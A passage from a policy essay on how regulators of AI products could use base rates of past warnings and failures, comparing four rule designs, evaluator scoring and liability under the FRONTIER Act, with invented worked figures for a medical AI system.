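The best-known attempt to count false alarms is a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They examined 88 supposed false alarms, cases where a government was said to have regulated a risk that wasn't real, and agreed that only four were false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The others were saccharin, food irradiation and a fungal disease of maize. Advocates of precaution often cite the result as proof that false alarms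 are rare.

Hansen and Tickner's study can't show how often warnings turn out to be false, because its 88 cases were all alleged false alarms. They upheld four of those allegations, and that share could be the same whether false alarms made up 1% of all warnings or 60%. A base rate for warnings would need a list of warnings made at the time, including the ones everybody has since forgotten. The sorting is also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner put some cases in a group where the jury was still out, and a less sympathetic reviewer might have counted several of those as false. Their result does support a narrower finding, that critics of regulation call things false alarms too readily.

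Even a good count of past warnings might not change many decisions. Suppose a regulator learned that only one in 20 warnings of a certain kind came true. If the harm would be £50 billion and the benefit £1 billion, the regulator should still refuse the system, because a 5% chance of harm is above the 2% at which expected harm equals the benefit, even though the warning is probably wrong.

This reasoning would let anyone block anything by claiming a large enough harm, so the estimated size of the harm should also be checked against past cases. Suppose similar warnings had overstated the damage tenfold. The estimated harm would then fall to £5 billion, the threshold would rise to 1/6, or about 17%, and a 5% chance of harm would no longer justify refusal. A rule for warnings should therefore require evidence of how often similar warnings came true and how large the harm was when they did.

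But there is good reason to treat the two sides differently. A developer holds the usage logs, test results and incident files, while a campaigner or worried employee usually has none of them. If people had to supply a base rate with each warning, most of those in a position to give one couldn't, and only the companies with the data could. When someone gives a warning, the regulator itself should look up the record, and treat a missing record as a reason to ask the developer for data.

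### Four ways to write the rule

A legislator could require only that a base rate appear on a form, let it decide the case, or choose something in between. In the example of the nurses' system, suppose the applicant is a company with 12 employees. All the figures are invented. The company estimates a 3% chance that a safety fault will force the system off the market within five years. As before, the regulator refuses anything above 20%, and 8% of the official class, AI medical devices, were withdrawn. Earlier applicants' products were withdrawn three times as often as the applicants had forecast.

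| Form of rule | What happens to the 3% | Easiest way to game it | Cost to a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the class and its record | It stands, with the 8% beside it | Choose a flattering class | Low if the regulator publishes the records |
| Comply or explain | It becomes 8% unless the company can justify 3% | Submit a stock explanation | Nothing to comply, but a good explanation takes expert help |
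| Default adjustment | It triples to 9% | Forecast 1%, which becomes 3% | Low, but a newcomer has no record that could earn it a smaller adjustment |
| Refusal above a threshold | It has no effect, and the 8% decides | Describe the product so that it falls into a better class | Very high if the class has a bad record |

Under all four rules this company gets its licence. The rules give different results if the official class is health products built on language models, half of which were withdrawn. A refusal threshold then rejects the system. Comply or explain rejects it unless the company can persuade the regulator that it differs from the withdrawn products. The default adjustment still lets it through at 9%, because it triples the company's forecast without using the 50% withdrawal rate. Disclosure leaves the decision to an official who sees both the forecast and the much higher withdrawal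 rate, but who may disregard the latter, as Kahneman's curriculum team disregarded its base rate.

A disclosure rule is the easiest of the four to defend because nobody is refused approval under it. An official reference class would remove most of the opportunities to game it.

Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to comply with a corporate governance code or explain why they don't, and their regulator regularly complains about boilerplate explanations. An AI regulator could do better by keeping the explanations and checking them later. If earlier explanations had correlated 0.4 with results, Kahneman and Tversky's formula would move the estimate 40% of the way from the 8% base rate to the company's 3%, giving 6%. Companies with good lawyers would probably still win more exceptions.

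Sponsors can respond to a default adjustment as they can to a mandatory uplift, by lowering their estimate before the percentage is added. The adjustment can also be right on average and still reject good systems, as the study of World Bank dams found. A fair version would let a company with a long record use its own past errors instead of the class average. That would favour large companies, since a developer with 30 earlier products could show that its forecasts had been accurate and a start-up couldn't.

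The refusal threshold is attractive because it is the hardest rule to argue around, but it can block a whole field. If the regulator refuses every product in a class, the class keeps its bad record however much the technology improves. A new class with no failures could also be stuck, because the regulator would need 14 cases without a failure to be 95% sure that the risk was below 20%, and nobody could supply those cases without a licence. A regulator that adopts a threshold therefore also needs to offer a limited licence, for a few hospitals and a fixed period, so that somebody can produce the evidence.

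Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small applicants. If assembling and defending a record costs £100,000, that is 5% of the budget of a company that spends £2 million and 0.01% for one that spends £1 billion. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with tiers. A developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It needs a licensed evaluator only if its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending exceeds $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says these thresholds let smaller companies spend their time building technology.

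That works for frontier models because the most dangerous ones cost a lot to train. It would be a mistake for the nurses' system, because a faulty tool from a company of 12 does as much damage per patient as one from a large company. The regulator can instead pay the fixed cost once by publishing the official class and its record for everyone to use.

### Data, scoring and liability

All four rules assume that somebody keeps an honest list of claims and outcomes, and claimants are poorly suited to that job. Flyvbjerg told Jakobsen and Mortensen (2026), in *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter*, that the people behind the bridge and tunnel between Denmark and Sweden wanted to publish only the analyses that showed a profit. He has helped governments in Hong Kong and England set up central bodies for large projects. Hong Kong placed its body at the centre of government, where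 it has prestige and influence, while frequent changes of government and of departmental responsibilities have made the English one's position less clear. For Denmark, he recommended putting such a body in the finance ministry or somewhere equally strong, with support from several parties so that it would last. An AI register would need the same protection, because its figures would embarrass ministers as well as companies.

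The FRONTIER Act would create some of the records needed to check developers' promises against incidents. Developers would have to publish a machine-readable report on each new model, with the stated aim of helping people verify their claims. Evaluators would have to keep their full reports for at least five years. But the yearly incident summaries, due from 2028, would be as anonymous as the states' summaries, and assessment reports sent to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The government would therefore have to match promises with incidents itself or give an independent body access to the records.

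Scoring is simple once the list exists. Suppose a developer made ten forecasts, giving each harm a 5% chance, and two of the harms occurred. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for a harm that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better:

(8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.18

Someone who had simply given every harm the class's base rate of 20% would have scored:

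(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

With its knowledge of its own product, the developer made worse forecasts than it would have made with none. Ten forecasts are too few to show that a developer is at fault, but a regulator that saw this pattern over a hundred would have good grounds to stop accepting the company's explanations. Forecasts can be scored only if somebody can check them, so the rule has to require numbers and dates.

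The FRONTIER Act comes close to scoring evaluators. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a strong reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to report every conceivable one, which would raise the number of false alarms. Anthropic's draft has the opposite problem. Its evaluators need no licence and developers may pay them, so, as the legal researcher Charlie Bullock warned, they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Scoring evaluators on both false alarms and missed dangers would discourage excessive reporting as well as lenient audits.

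Liability is the last support, and Flyvbjerg has come to favor it more. He told Jakobsen and Mortensen that some countries have begun to sue people who make misleading forecasts, and that forecasters in Australia, one of the first, have become more disciplined. He gave no figures, so this is an expert's impression. In one Australian case, the engineering firm AECOM agreed in 2015 to pay about A$280 million to settle claims over its traffic forecasts for a road tunnel in Brisbane. Flyvbjerg added that Denmark has similar legal tools but doesn't enforce them.

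The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in their model reports, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Like the state laws, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also makes licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A developer or evaluator who was honestly optimistic about a model's risks would therefore not be liable under these provisions.

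Companies should have some legal protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, because good forecasters are sometimes unlucky. A company that correctly gives each of 20 harms a 5% chance has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. If it could be sued whenever one happened, it would stop forecasting or inflate its estimates. With a base-rate requirement, it would be better to base liability on whether a claim was reasonable given the company's record at the time. A developer that left its earlier failures out of an application would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.
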